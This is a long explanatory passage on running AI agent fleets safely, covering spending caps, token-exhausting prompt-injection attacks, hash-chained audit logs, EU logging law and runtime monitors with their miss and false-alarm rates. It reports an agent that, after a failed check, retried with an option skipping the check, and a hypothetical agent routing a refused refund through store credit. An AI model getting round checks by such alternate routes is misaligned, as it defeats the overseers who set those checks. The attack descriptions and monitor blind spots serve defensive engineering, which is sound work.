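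Ye and Tan are stricter and require the children's allowances to add up to no more than the parent's. They suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and unexpected usage, and returning what finished agents did not use to a common pool. In their test, three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics shared 100,000 tokens per topic. The allocations never exceeded the total, but the agent that used 56,000 tokens was in this same test. Dividing a budget correctly keeps an agent within its share only if the software also enforces that share before the agent uses the tokens.

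Khan tested the race by starting three child agents at the same time under one budget. Each child made one model call. The software estimated that a call would cost at most 31 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the actual cost was 23.

| Design | Budget | Children served | Total spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared total, check first and record later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
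| Shared total with locked reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared total with locked reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unsynchronised design overshot every time, because all three children read the full 60 units as available before any had recorded its spending. The three disciplined designs never overshot, including the one tested at two budget sizes. As in the earlier comparison, the runs were almost identical, and Khan presents the test as a demonstration of the mechanism, not a measure of how often the race condition occurs.

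Khan found that the faulty design overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a budget of 69 units was enough to hide the bug. An operator testing a gateway should therefore set the cap below the combined cost of the simultaneous requests.

The safe designs also served fewer children than the budget allowed. Two calls cost 46 units, within the budget of 60, but with locked reservations the gateway refused the second child because the first child's 31 units were still on hold. Had the second child waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been free, which was enough. A gateway should therefore tell the harness why it refused a call. If open reservations are the reason, the agent can retry after a few seconds, but if the budget is spent, it should stop.

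Separate shares did worse at 60 units. Each child got 20, too little for any call, so the whole budget went unused. A shared pool avoids this but may divide the budget unevenly. When Khan ran four agents on one pool in Rig, a Rust agent framework, they completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls.

Rust's compiler can guarantee that a value has only one owner, so in Khan's library, a program that copies a budget, or spends from it after dividing it up, does not compile. Khan wrote the faulty design in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them. The compiler's checks protect against a programmer forgetting the lock, which is a real danger in code that starts many agents, but they do not make the cap stronger. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimate also stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

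The compiler's guarantee also covers only one running program. If the refund company runs several copies of its gateway to handle the traffic, each copy has its own total. The copies need to share one total, usually in a database, and make their reservations there. Khan outlines such a service but has not built it.

### What a safe estimate costs

Reserving the maximum for a refund is easy because the tool call contains the exact amount. A model call is harder because nobody knows in advance how long the reply will be. Chen and colleagues reserve the length of the request, plus any safety margin, plus the longest reply they allow, which is 16,000 tokens for one of their two models. At that setting, if a request of 4,000 tokens got a reply of 400, the system would reserve 20,000 tokens and use 4,400. Lowering the reply limit to 1,000 would reduce the reservation to 5,000 but could cut off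 a long answer.

By default, Khan's software reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times but the median was only 2.5, so a minority of calls caused much of the excess. The software estimates tokens from the size of the request in bytes and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. Most of that margin is necessary, because the true count for nested tool descriptions was up to 1.88 times the raw estimate. A version that adjusts its estimate as it runs lowered the median to 2.1. Counting with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brought the median close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

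On a prepaid account, the excess ties up money. Khan gives the example of 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, which cost $500 but require $3,000 in reservations. If the provider bills afterwards, the reservation ties up no money but can still cause refusals. Suppose the refund company allows $10 an hour for model calls, and each call costs 2 cents but reserves 12. Fifty calls in progress reserve $6, so the gateway starts refusing calls once the agents have spent $4. In a single-agent trial with Rig and a cap of five cents, Khan's software served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest with about a fifth of the money unspent.

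Hidden reasoning can make a call cost more than its supposed maximum, because some models' limit on reply length does not cover the reasoning the provider bills for. Khan excludes such models from the guarantee and recommends first setting the provider's own limit on reasoning, then adding that amount to each reservation. This still takes some tuning, as early settings were off by a factor of ten. A gateway can detect the problem when the bill for a call comes in. If a call has cost more than its reservation, Chen and colleagues' system treats this as a fault and ends the run so that the task cannot keep overspending.

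Settlement also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan points to four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures in one agent library, Pydantic AI, and simulated how such errors affect a cap. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, with an average overrun of 14%. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 went over, with an average overrun of 138%. Correcting the total against the true bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions, with an average overrun of 23%.

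If the harness cancels a reply halfway, there may be no final usage figure. The gateway should then keep the full reservation until the bill arrives, as with the refund that timed out.

### Where to put the cap

For the refund company, the fleet cap belongs in the gateway, because every refund passes through it. Caps set elsewhere are useful as outer limits, in case the gateway fails or an agent finds a way around it.

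| Place | Can it refuse in advance? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Yes, if it reserves | Counts only its own agents |
| Gateway | Yes, if it reserves | Misses calls that do not pass through it |
| Model provider, per call | Yes, by limiting the reply | Keeps no total, and may not cover hidden reasoning |
| Model provider or cloud account | Depends on the provider | May only alert, may act late, and may stop unrelated work |
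| Payment card or prepaid wallet | Yes, once the balance is used up | Payments already under way |
| Signed payment mandate | Only if someone keeps count | Two sellers may accept the same mandate |

Khan's list of provider-side limits includes organisation-wide spending limits at OpenAI, per-workspace limits at Anthropic, and "budget actions" at Amazon Web Services that automatically cut off service when spending reaches a threshold. Khan does not say how long after the spending the cut-off happens, and that delay determines how much an operator can lose.

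A "budget" on a settings page may only send somebody an email, without stopping the spending. An operator can test this by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test account, running a loop of small calls, and recording when the alert arrives, whether and when the provider starts refusing calls, and how much the final bill is. The test has to use the same service and account type as the real agents, because another product from the same company may behave differently.

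A cut-off that relies on Amazon's day-old billing data would still help when agents overspend slowly. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. A limit that took effect a day late would have saved most of that, but it would not help with a fault that costs $20,000 a minute.

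An account limit may also block everything else that uses the account. If the refund agents share an account with the company's website, a runaway agent could use up the limit and stop the website's chat assistant from working. A separate account for the agents avoids this.

An operator can give an agent that buys things its own payment card with a low limit, and the card issuer will decline anything above it. A card limit does not help the refund company, whose money leaves through its merchant account. If its payment service allows it, the company could pay refunds from a separate balance that a person tops up, so that the agents cannot pay out more than the balance even if the gateway fails. Wallets for agents work similarly. Khan describes one, ATXP, whose gateway refuses further requests when the wallet is empty but cannot stop a request already under way from exceeding the balance.

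A signed payment mandate is a digital document in which a customer or company authorises an agent to buy certain things up to a certain amount. The signature proves that someone agreed to the terms, but not how much of the amount is left. An agent with a $200 mandate could spend $400 by presenting it to two shops at the same moment, which is the same race as before. The shops therefore need to ask a common service, such as the card issuer, to reserve the money.

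### Using up a budget on purpose

A hard cap lets attackers stop the agent by using up its budget. Chen and colleagues count this among an attacker's goals, alongside running up the victim's bill. In their scenario, the attacker controls some of the text the agent reads through its tools but cannot tamper with the gateway.

Their system fixes the list of subtasks before the agent starts. When the agent claims to have finished one, the system checks the business's own records before unlocking the next. Each subtask receives a token allowance based on what harmless runs needed, set near the top of that range with 2% added. One equation describes the whole account:

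H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃

The run's total (H) is the sum of the tokens already spent (S), the reservations still open (P), and what remains in the subtasks' accounts (A₁), the general pool (A₂) and the recovery pool (A₃). Tokens only move between these categories. The recovery pool starts with a tenth of the total and allows three attempts per run.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telecoms and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, the budgets made little difference. Both versions completed 76% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, and token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the version with budgets completed 86% of tasks and the version without them completed 83%.

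The attacks padded a tool's output with repetitive text, slipped long messages into the conversation, or returned false timeout errors. These are the Qwen results at the highest intensity of each:

| Attack | Tokens per task, no budgets | Tokens per task, with budgets | Tasks completed, no budgets and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with budgets |
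| Four inserted messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The system prevents more than three-quarters of the token use from padded output. It makes little difference to false timeouts, which use few extra tokens even without it.

An attacker can still deny service. When Chen and colleagues switched off the recovery pool, task completion across all intensities fell from 58% to 21% under inserted messages, from 64% to 23% under padded output and from 55% to 31% under false timeouts. Recovery helps because the system rebuilds the conversation from verified records and leaves out suspect material, so the attacker has to start again. But the pool is finite, and with four inserted messages the agent with budgets completed fewer tasks than the one without, which used more tokens and carried on. An operator who cares more about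 finishing the work than about the bill might reasonably prefer a looser cap.

These attacks followed fixed scripts, and an attacker who knew the budget sizes could probably do more damage. Each task in the tests also had its own budget, so an attack on one customer's task could not use up another customer's budget.

The refund company's fleet cap has no such separation. An attacker who gets 125 false claims of $200 past the agents takes $25,000 and also stops refunds for everyone else. Limiting each customer to $400 a day would force the attacker to use at least 63 accounts, which is harder to do and easier to notice. The company could also set aside $5,000 of the hourly allowance for staff-approved refunds, so urgent genuine claims still go through after the agents use up the rest.

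Charging the maximum for unknown outcomes gives attackers another way to tie up the budget. An attacker who controls an outside service that the agent calls can leave every call unanswered, so that each one holds its full reservation. The gateway should limit how much of the budget any one service can tie up. Once a service reaches that limit, the gateway can stop calling it while the agents continue their other work.

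## Recording what agents did, in a form others can trust

The gateway's running total shows the refund company how much its agents have paid out this hour, but not to whom, why or on whose authority. After a fault, staff need those details to tell the wrong refunds from the right ones. A bank, a customer or a regulator may want them too, and may not trust the company to report them accurately.

An agent is auditable when authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Reconstruction depends on what each log entry contains and when the gateway writes it, while verification depends on who could have changed the entry since.

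### One refund in two entries

The gateway that enforces the cap is also the best place to write the audit trail. Logging inside the harness works only if every programmer remembers to use it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) analysed ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework of about 135,000 lines. ZeroClaw had a component for reporting events in a standard form, but 68 of its 200 files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. The framework also had no structured record of what its agents did.

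The record for the $40 kettle at the invented refund company might look like this. The gateway writes the middle column before it contacts the payment service and the right-hand column after it gets a reply.

| Field | Before the refund | After the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry and time | 48211, 14:03:07.2 | 48214, 14:03:08.9 |
| Request ID | refund-77120 | refund-77120 |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 17, version 4.2; exact model release | |
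| Acting for | Customer service, at the request of customer 5093 | |
| Task and parent | Case 9031; parent entry 48190 | |
| Material read | Customer's email, order record, refund policy | |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund: order 77120, $40 | |
| Permission | Allowed by policy version 12: first refund on this order, under $200 | |
| Hourly budget | $3,120 spent; reservations rise from $80 to $120 | $3,160 spent, $80 reserved |
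| Result | | Paid, payment reference P-551 |
| Way to reverse | Ask the customer to repay | Quote P-551 |

The permission field records the rule and its version, because the policy may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If a person approved the action, the entry also needs that person's identity, the time, and the text on the approval screen. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident records of agents' actions, recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the exact action. Without that signature, anyone who can write to the log could falsely record a manager's approval.

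Because the reversal should be recorded before a call runs, the gateway can hold any call with an empty reversal field until a person approves it.

The trail should also include refused calls, since a burst of refusals is often an early sign of a fault. Yu recommends running the audit step last, after the authorisation and budget checks, but a call that fails either check may then never reach the audit step, so those checks need to write their own entries.

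### Why the gateway writes before it acts

If the gateway logged each refund only afterwards, and crashed between sending the request and writing the entry, the $40 would be gone and the trail would not show that an agent had asked for it. If it logged each refund only beforehand, the trail would not show whether the payment service had paid or rejected it.

The gateway has to save the initial entry to permanent storage before it sends the request, since a crash would erase an entry still in memory. It can save the entry in the same database transaction as the reservation, so that neither exists without the other. If it cannot write the entry, it should refuse the refund, which means that a broken log stops all refunds. The company may let agents keep reading orders while the log is down, but it will not know afterwards which agents read which orders.

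An entry without an outcome proves only that the gateway allowed the refund and was about to send it. As with a timeout, the customer may or may not have the money. An investigator has to look up the request ID with the payment service, then add a new entry with the answer and leave the old one unchanged. An outcome without an earlier entry is more worrying, because it suggests that somebody removed the entry or that a refund was sent outside the normal route.

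Yu's audit pattern writes an entry before each action, another after it, and a different kind of entry if the action fails. In Yu's abbreviated example code, the failure entry contains the function's name but not the session. If two agents called the same function at once, nobody could tell from the log which call had failed. Including the same request ID in the failure entry and the entry written before the action solves this.

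Agent Flight Recorder puts the proposed action and its effects in one event, so the event cannot be complete until the action is over. An operator adopting that format should record them as separate events.

### Following a task across agents and companies

A supervising agent gave refund agent 17 the kettle case, and agent 17 asked an agent at the courier company whether the parcel had arrived damaged.

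```
Case 9031
  48190   supervising agent 2   start refund agent 17
    48207   refund agent 17     ask courier's agent about damage
      C-881   courier's agent   read delivery record
    48211   refund agent 17     issue refund, $40
```

Every entry includes the case number and the number of its parent, the action that led to it. An investigator can trace the refund back through these parents to the supervising agent and the customer's email. If agent 2 was faulty, the investigator can follow the links down to find every action it set in motion. Timestamps are a poor substitute for these links because two companies' clocks may differ by more than the time a tool call takes.

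Parent links miss some kinds of influence. Suppose agent 12 reads a malicious email on Monday and copies part of it into the customer's file. On Tuesday, agent 17 reads the file and pays out $200. Neither agent started the other, so no parent link connects them, but the "material read" field does. This is why Agent Flight Recorder includes the sources an agent consulted and a code for checking that their content has not changed. The trail records what the agent read and what it did next, but a person still has to judge whether one caused the other.

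An identifier received from another company doesn't prove who sent it, since anybody could send case number 9031 to the courier's agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the requesting company send a signed statement of what it has authorised, along with a reference to the parent event in its own log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies that do not want to share their logs. Each company publishes a signed reference to a log entry and a few non-sensitive details, so an auditor can confirm that the entries belong together without reading the confidential parts.

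Inside one company, the team that runs the software for starting and coordinating agents has to keep the identifiers consistent, because the makers of the individual agents see only their own part of the case.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share. It describes work as spans. Each span is one timed operation, with its own identifier and that of its parent span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add common names for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the tokens used, the model requested and the model that replied. A company that uses these names can switch monitoring products without rewriting its logging.

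The conventions are still in development. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists new rules for agents or tools in several recent versions, and version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider. A saved search that uses the old name would silently miss newer records. An operator should record the version of the conventions in each entry or convert all entries to a fixed format of its own.

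Even a finished version would not be an audit trail. The conventions mostly describe model calls, so the refund company would have to add its own fields for the permission decision, the budget and the reversal. Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save space. If the company kept one trace in ten, it would have no record of most refunds. OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span only after the operation has ended, so a crash can erase the record of the action an investigator wants to see.

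The company can use OpenTelemetry for debugging and copy its trace identifier into the audit trail, so that an investigator can go from a refund's audit record to the technical details, if they still exist.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they choose a tool call. Yu wants the audit trail to include this reasoning so that people can see why the agent acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it, because reasoning text differs between providers and model versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. The provider's contract may also forbid customers to log it.

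The reasoning can save an investigator a lot of time. In the earlier example of the misread policy clause, every tool call looks normal, but if the reasoning in a hundred cases contains the same wrong sentence about opened packaging, staff will find the clause in minutes.

An agent's stated reasoning is also text the model generated, and it may omit what actually influenced the agent's choice. An agent that followed an instruction hidden in an email might write that it acted because the customer had a valid claim. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

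The refund company should probably store whatever reasoning it is allowed to keep separately from the main trail, keep it for a shorter time, and use it to find leads for investigations. It can get firmer evidence by requiring a reason in the tool call itself. If every refund request has to cite a policy clause, a person can compare the clause with the order without relying on the agent's account of its own thinking.

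### Chaining the entries together

An employee who had sent $160 to a friend might later want to edit the trail. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length. The gateway calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes have 64 characters. A toy function that is easier to follow multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. Starting from a code of 100, it gives three refunds of $40, $60 and $25 the codes 740, 240 and 705. Now somebody changes the second refund to $160.

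| Refund | Original code | Code from a recheck after the edit | Code if the editor rewrites the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| $60, changed to $160 | 240 | 340 (stored code is 240) | 340 |
| $25 | 705 | 405 (stored code is 705) | 405 |

If the editor changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the codes finds a mismatch at the second entry. A careful editor will also replace the stored codes, as in the last column, and recalculating them will then find no mismatch. The edit can then be detected only if someone else has a copy of the original final code, 705.

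Deleting the $25 refund is easier still, because the chain then ends at 240 and every remaining code is correct. Again, only an outside copy of 705 would reveal the deletion. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. That is true only if the auditors already know what the last code should be, or if the entries carry signatures an attacker cannot forge and the auditors know how many entries there should be.

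The refund company therefore has to send the latest code to a place where its administrators cannot change it. This could be an auditor's mailbox, a storage account that another department controls, or a service that signs and dates whatever it receives. The company sends only the code, so the recipient learns nothing about customers. Entries written since the last copy are unprotected, so if the company sends a copy every minute, an attacker can rewrite only about the last minute of history.

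The toy function is far too weak for real use. A refund of $1,060 as the second entry would also give 240, so an editor could make that change without changing any of the codes in the chain. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 code.

### True entries and missing entries

A chain that passes every check proves that the entries are the ones the gateway wrote. If a bug makes the gateway write $40 when it has paid $400, the wrong amount will still pass every check. An attacker who takes over the gateway can then write false entries that also pass, but earlier entries remain safe if a copy of the code is held elsewhere.

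The chain also cannot reveal an entry that the gateway never wrote. If an agent finds a second way to reach the payment service, any refunds it makes that way leave no gap in the numbering. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. They suggest, but have not built, a version in which the gateway runs on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder to switch the recording off.

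An easier check is to compare the trail with records that somebody else keeps, such as the payment service's list of refunds. If that list shows 3,601 refunds for the day and the trail shows 3,600, the trail is missing one, and the reference number identifies it. The same comparison reveals the $400 refund that the gateway recorded as $40. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of what an agent did on their behalf, which would add another check because a customer may notice an action that is wrong or absent.

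Such comparisons work well for payments but badly for checking which customer files an agent opened, because there is no outside record of that unless the database keeps its own log.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds, and what it costs

The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues extends the hash chain in two ways. After every 100 events, the software combines their codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code remains for the batch. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the company prove that an event belongs to the batch by showing about seven codes instead of all 100 events. The software then combines the batch's code with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite.

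Bindschaedler and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a log of 10,000 artificial events. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, including the last two. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people.

| Version | Median time per event | Size per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain logging | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
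| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With batches | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With published codes | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The 90% figure means that the hash chain detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed a change to the last event because no later event depended on it. These percentages reflect the logic of the design more than its resistance to an attacker, since the simulated attacker left the later codes unchanged. If no outside copy existed, an attacker who recalculated those codes would have evaded the chain every time and could have rebuilt the batch codes too. Protection against a capable insider comes from the published codes.

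The full system takes about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, which is negligible for a refund that takes over a second. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the software has to seal the batch and sign its code, though a live system could do the signing in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of a coding agent and found a similar pattern, but those runs contained only 38 events and no approvals or delegation.

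Publishing costs more, and how much more depends on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and used it to project the fees. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those rates, the refund company, with 21 million entries a year (a figure invented for this example), would pay about $480 a year on the cheaper network or $1.4 million on Ethereum.

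Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service. A public blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. Only the hashes are public, so if the company loses the log entries, the blockchain still proves that a log existed, but the entries can't be recovered from it.

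The structured format may be more useful to most operators than the cryptography. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned just that one. This advantage also appeared in the version without hashing. The comparison somewhat favors the new format, since the plain log was also in JSON and software could have searched it by field.

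Ojewale and colleagues' trail has a different purpose. It covers a model's life from training data and tests to deployment and updates, and gives equal weight to human decisions such as approvals and waivers. In one of their scenarios, a customer complains about a bank's mortgage chatbot, and the bank has to work out which version was live that day, with which settings, and who had approved it. That information is often spread across configuration files and email threads.

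They built a small working prototype that chains entries with SHA-256 from a fixed starting value. They describe its overhead as modest but report no measurements of speed or detection. The refund company could use both kinds of record. The entry for the kettle shows that agent version 4.2 acted under policy version 12, and a trail like that of Ojewale and colleagues would show who approved each version and on what evidence.

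### Secrets, personal data and how long to keep them

An audit trail puts much of what an attacker would want to read in one place, so passwords and access keys should never enter it. The gateway can identify the key it used by a label, such as "refund key 3", and remove anything that looks like a key from tool arguments and results before recording them. OpenTelemetry omits the full text of prompts and replies by default, though operators can turn it on, and warns that this text is likely to contain personal data.

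Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a more restricted log. With a plain hash, someone who suspects that an entry concerns a particular email address can check by hashing that address and comparing the results. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

If a log includes full prompts, they take up most of the space. Suppose the company handles 150 cases an hour, each with eight tool calls, and each call produces two entries of one kilobyte. That comes to about 21 gigabytes a year. Storing the whole prompt behind each call, at 80 kilobytes each, would add about 840 gigabytes a year. Because each prompt repeats most of the one before, the company can save much of that space by storing every message only once.

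If a customer asks the company to erase their details, deleting the entries would break the chain, because each entry depends on the one before it. The usual solution is to chain only the hashes, with the random value included, and store the details elsewhere in encrypted form. The company can then destroy the encryption key, which makes the details unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event separately, so an auditor investigating three events can receive only those three keys. But the software calculates these keys from one key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate an event's key after it is deleted. The refund company would do better to create an independent random key for each customer. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, depends on the case, including whether the remaining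 details still identify the person.

The company might keep the main entries for eighteen months and the prompts and reasoning for thirty days (both figures are invented). It should suspend deletion as soon as it learns of an incident, because people may not discover a slow fault for weeks, when the most useful material is about to expire.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be useful for identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release, and overseeing its operation.

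Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

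An agent that refunds kettles is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not apply to it. The articles probably would apply if the same company used agents to decide who may buy on credit. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. A company could therefore have the logs the law requires and still be unable to show a sceptical customer that nobody had edited them.

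## Detecting trouble and stopping the agents

An audit trail limits a loss only if a person or program reads it while the fault is still happening. Reading it the next day helps with repairs but doesn't reduce t, the number of minutes until the agents stop.

### Signals that can start a playbook

The most direct sign of trouble is that an agent has reached a cap or a threshold set below it. This check misses slow faults, such as the misread policy clause at the hypothetical refund company.

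The rate and mix of tool calls can reveal a fault earlier. The fifty agents together normally issue two or three refunds a minute, so thirty in one minute is alarming even though they come to only $1,200. The mix is useful when the rate looks normal. If the agents usually read the order record before each refund, but skipped this step for half of the last hundred refunds, something has gone wrong with how they decide on refunds.

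Repeated failures are also a sign of trouble. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent at its second failed or badly formed tool call. Of the 139 stops, 85% were justified, compared with 56% if runs had been stopped at random.

Another warning sign is an agent that is refused and then tries to do the same thing another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. At the refund company, an agent whose $260 refund was refused might issue $260 of store credit through a different tool. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, recommend watching for a jump in refusals followed by requests that succeed. In auto mode, a second model reviews the coding agent's riskier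 tool calls. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present.

Complaints from outside can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. Customers who received too much money seldom write in, so the first complaint may come from a bank or the payment service. If the refund agents also answer the company's mailbox, a complaint about them may never reach a person, so messages about wrong payments need a separate route to staff.

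### Fixed rules, statistical alarms and a second model

A fixed rule flags any action that meets a written condition. Such rules take little compute and are easy to explain, but a rule based only on the type of action also flags legitimate work. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a kind of risky action, and ran them over recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless sessions. In the banking sessions, which most resemble the refund case, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless sessions. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment. They would probably do better at the refund company, whose gateway records approvals.

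The warnings also came late. In 52.4% of successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, but the median lead was one tool call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at the harmful call itself. A person could not react in that time, so software has to hold the call.

More specific rules raise fewer false alarms. The refund company could require every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order, but the gateway must take the card number directly from the order database's reply. Kekatos and colleagues tested a naive check on where a payee's details had come from. One planted line of text defeated it in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

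A statistical alarm learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained one only on healthy runs. It caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. On the same runs, a fixed check that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

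A fixed check can still fail if its details are wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a similar rule, which stopped an agent if its answer contained a number found in none of its tool results. Only 24% of those stops were justified, partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as figures.

Statistical alarms need fresh training data whenever the agents change. Dubey calibrated an alarm on one model's runs and applied it to another model doing the same work. The alarm flagged 75% of the healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. After each model upgrade, the refund company would have to collect new normal runs before relying on the alarm.

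A second model can judge whether an action fits the request, which is hard to check with a fixed rule. On a separate set of cases, Dubey's model judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted material in the prompt. The statistical alarm caught all of the corrupted-prompt cases, which is a good reason to use both. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise abnormal runs, and that a small model trained for the job did better.

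Auto mode reviews an agent's actions in two stages. The first is quick and cautious. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations or the results of its tool calls, so neither the agent nor a malicious web page can use them to get an action approved.

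The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* is a second-hand summary of an outside test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Some actions never reached the reviewing model because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the user's project, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those that should have reached it.

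Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous commands than automated checks do. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests. Anthropic sells the product, and real staff may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline with repetition is a reason to send people few alarms.

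### Forty alarms a day, four of them real

The refund company issues 3,600 refunds a day. Suppose 4 of them are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful refunds but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will flag an average of 3.8 harmful refunds and about 36 good ones a day, so about 4 of its 40 daily alarms will be real.

The table applies the error rates above to the same 3,600 refunds. The rates come from other kinds of work, and some are per session instead of per action, so the table is useful for seeing how much false alarms matter but is a weaker guide to how each monitor would perform on refunds.

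| Monitor | False alarms a day | Harmful refunds flagged, out of 4 | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 36 | 3.8 | 10% |
| General approval rules, banking sessions | 2,848 | 3.9 | 0.1% |
| Statistical alarm | 611 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| Model judge | 187 | 2.2 | 1% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 306 | 3.7 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 14 | 3.3 | 19% |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | None seen, perhaps up to 84 | 3.8 | 4% or more |

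The last row needs a range because it is based on so few healthy runs. Dubey later checked another 64 healthy runs and again found no false alarms, but even 127 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.3%.

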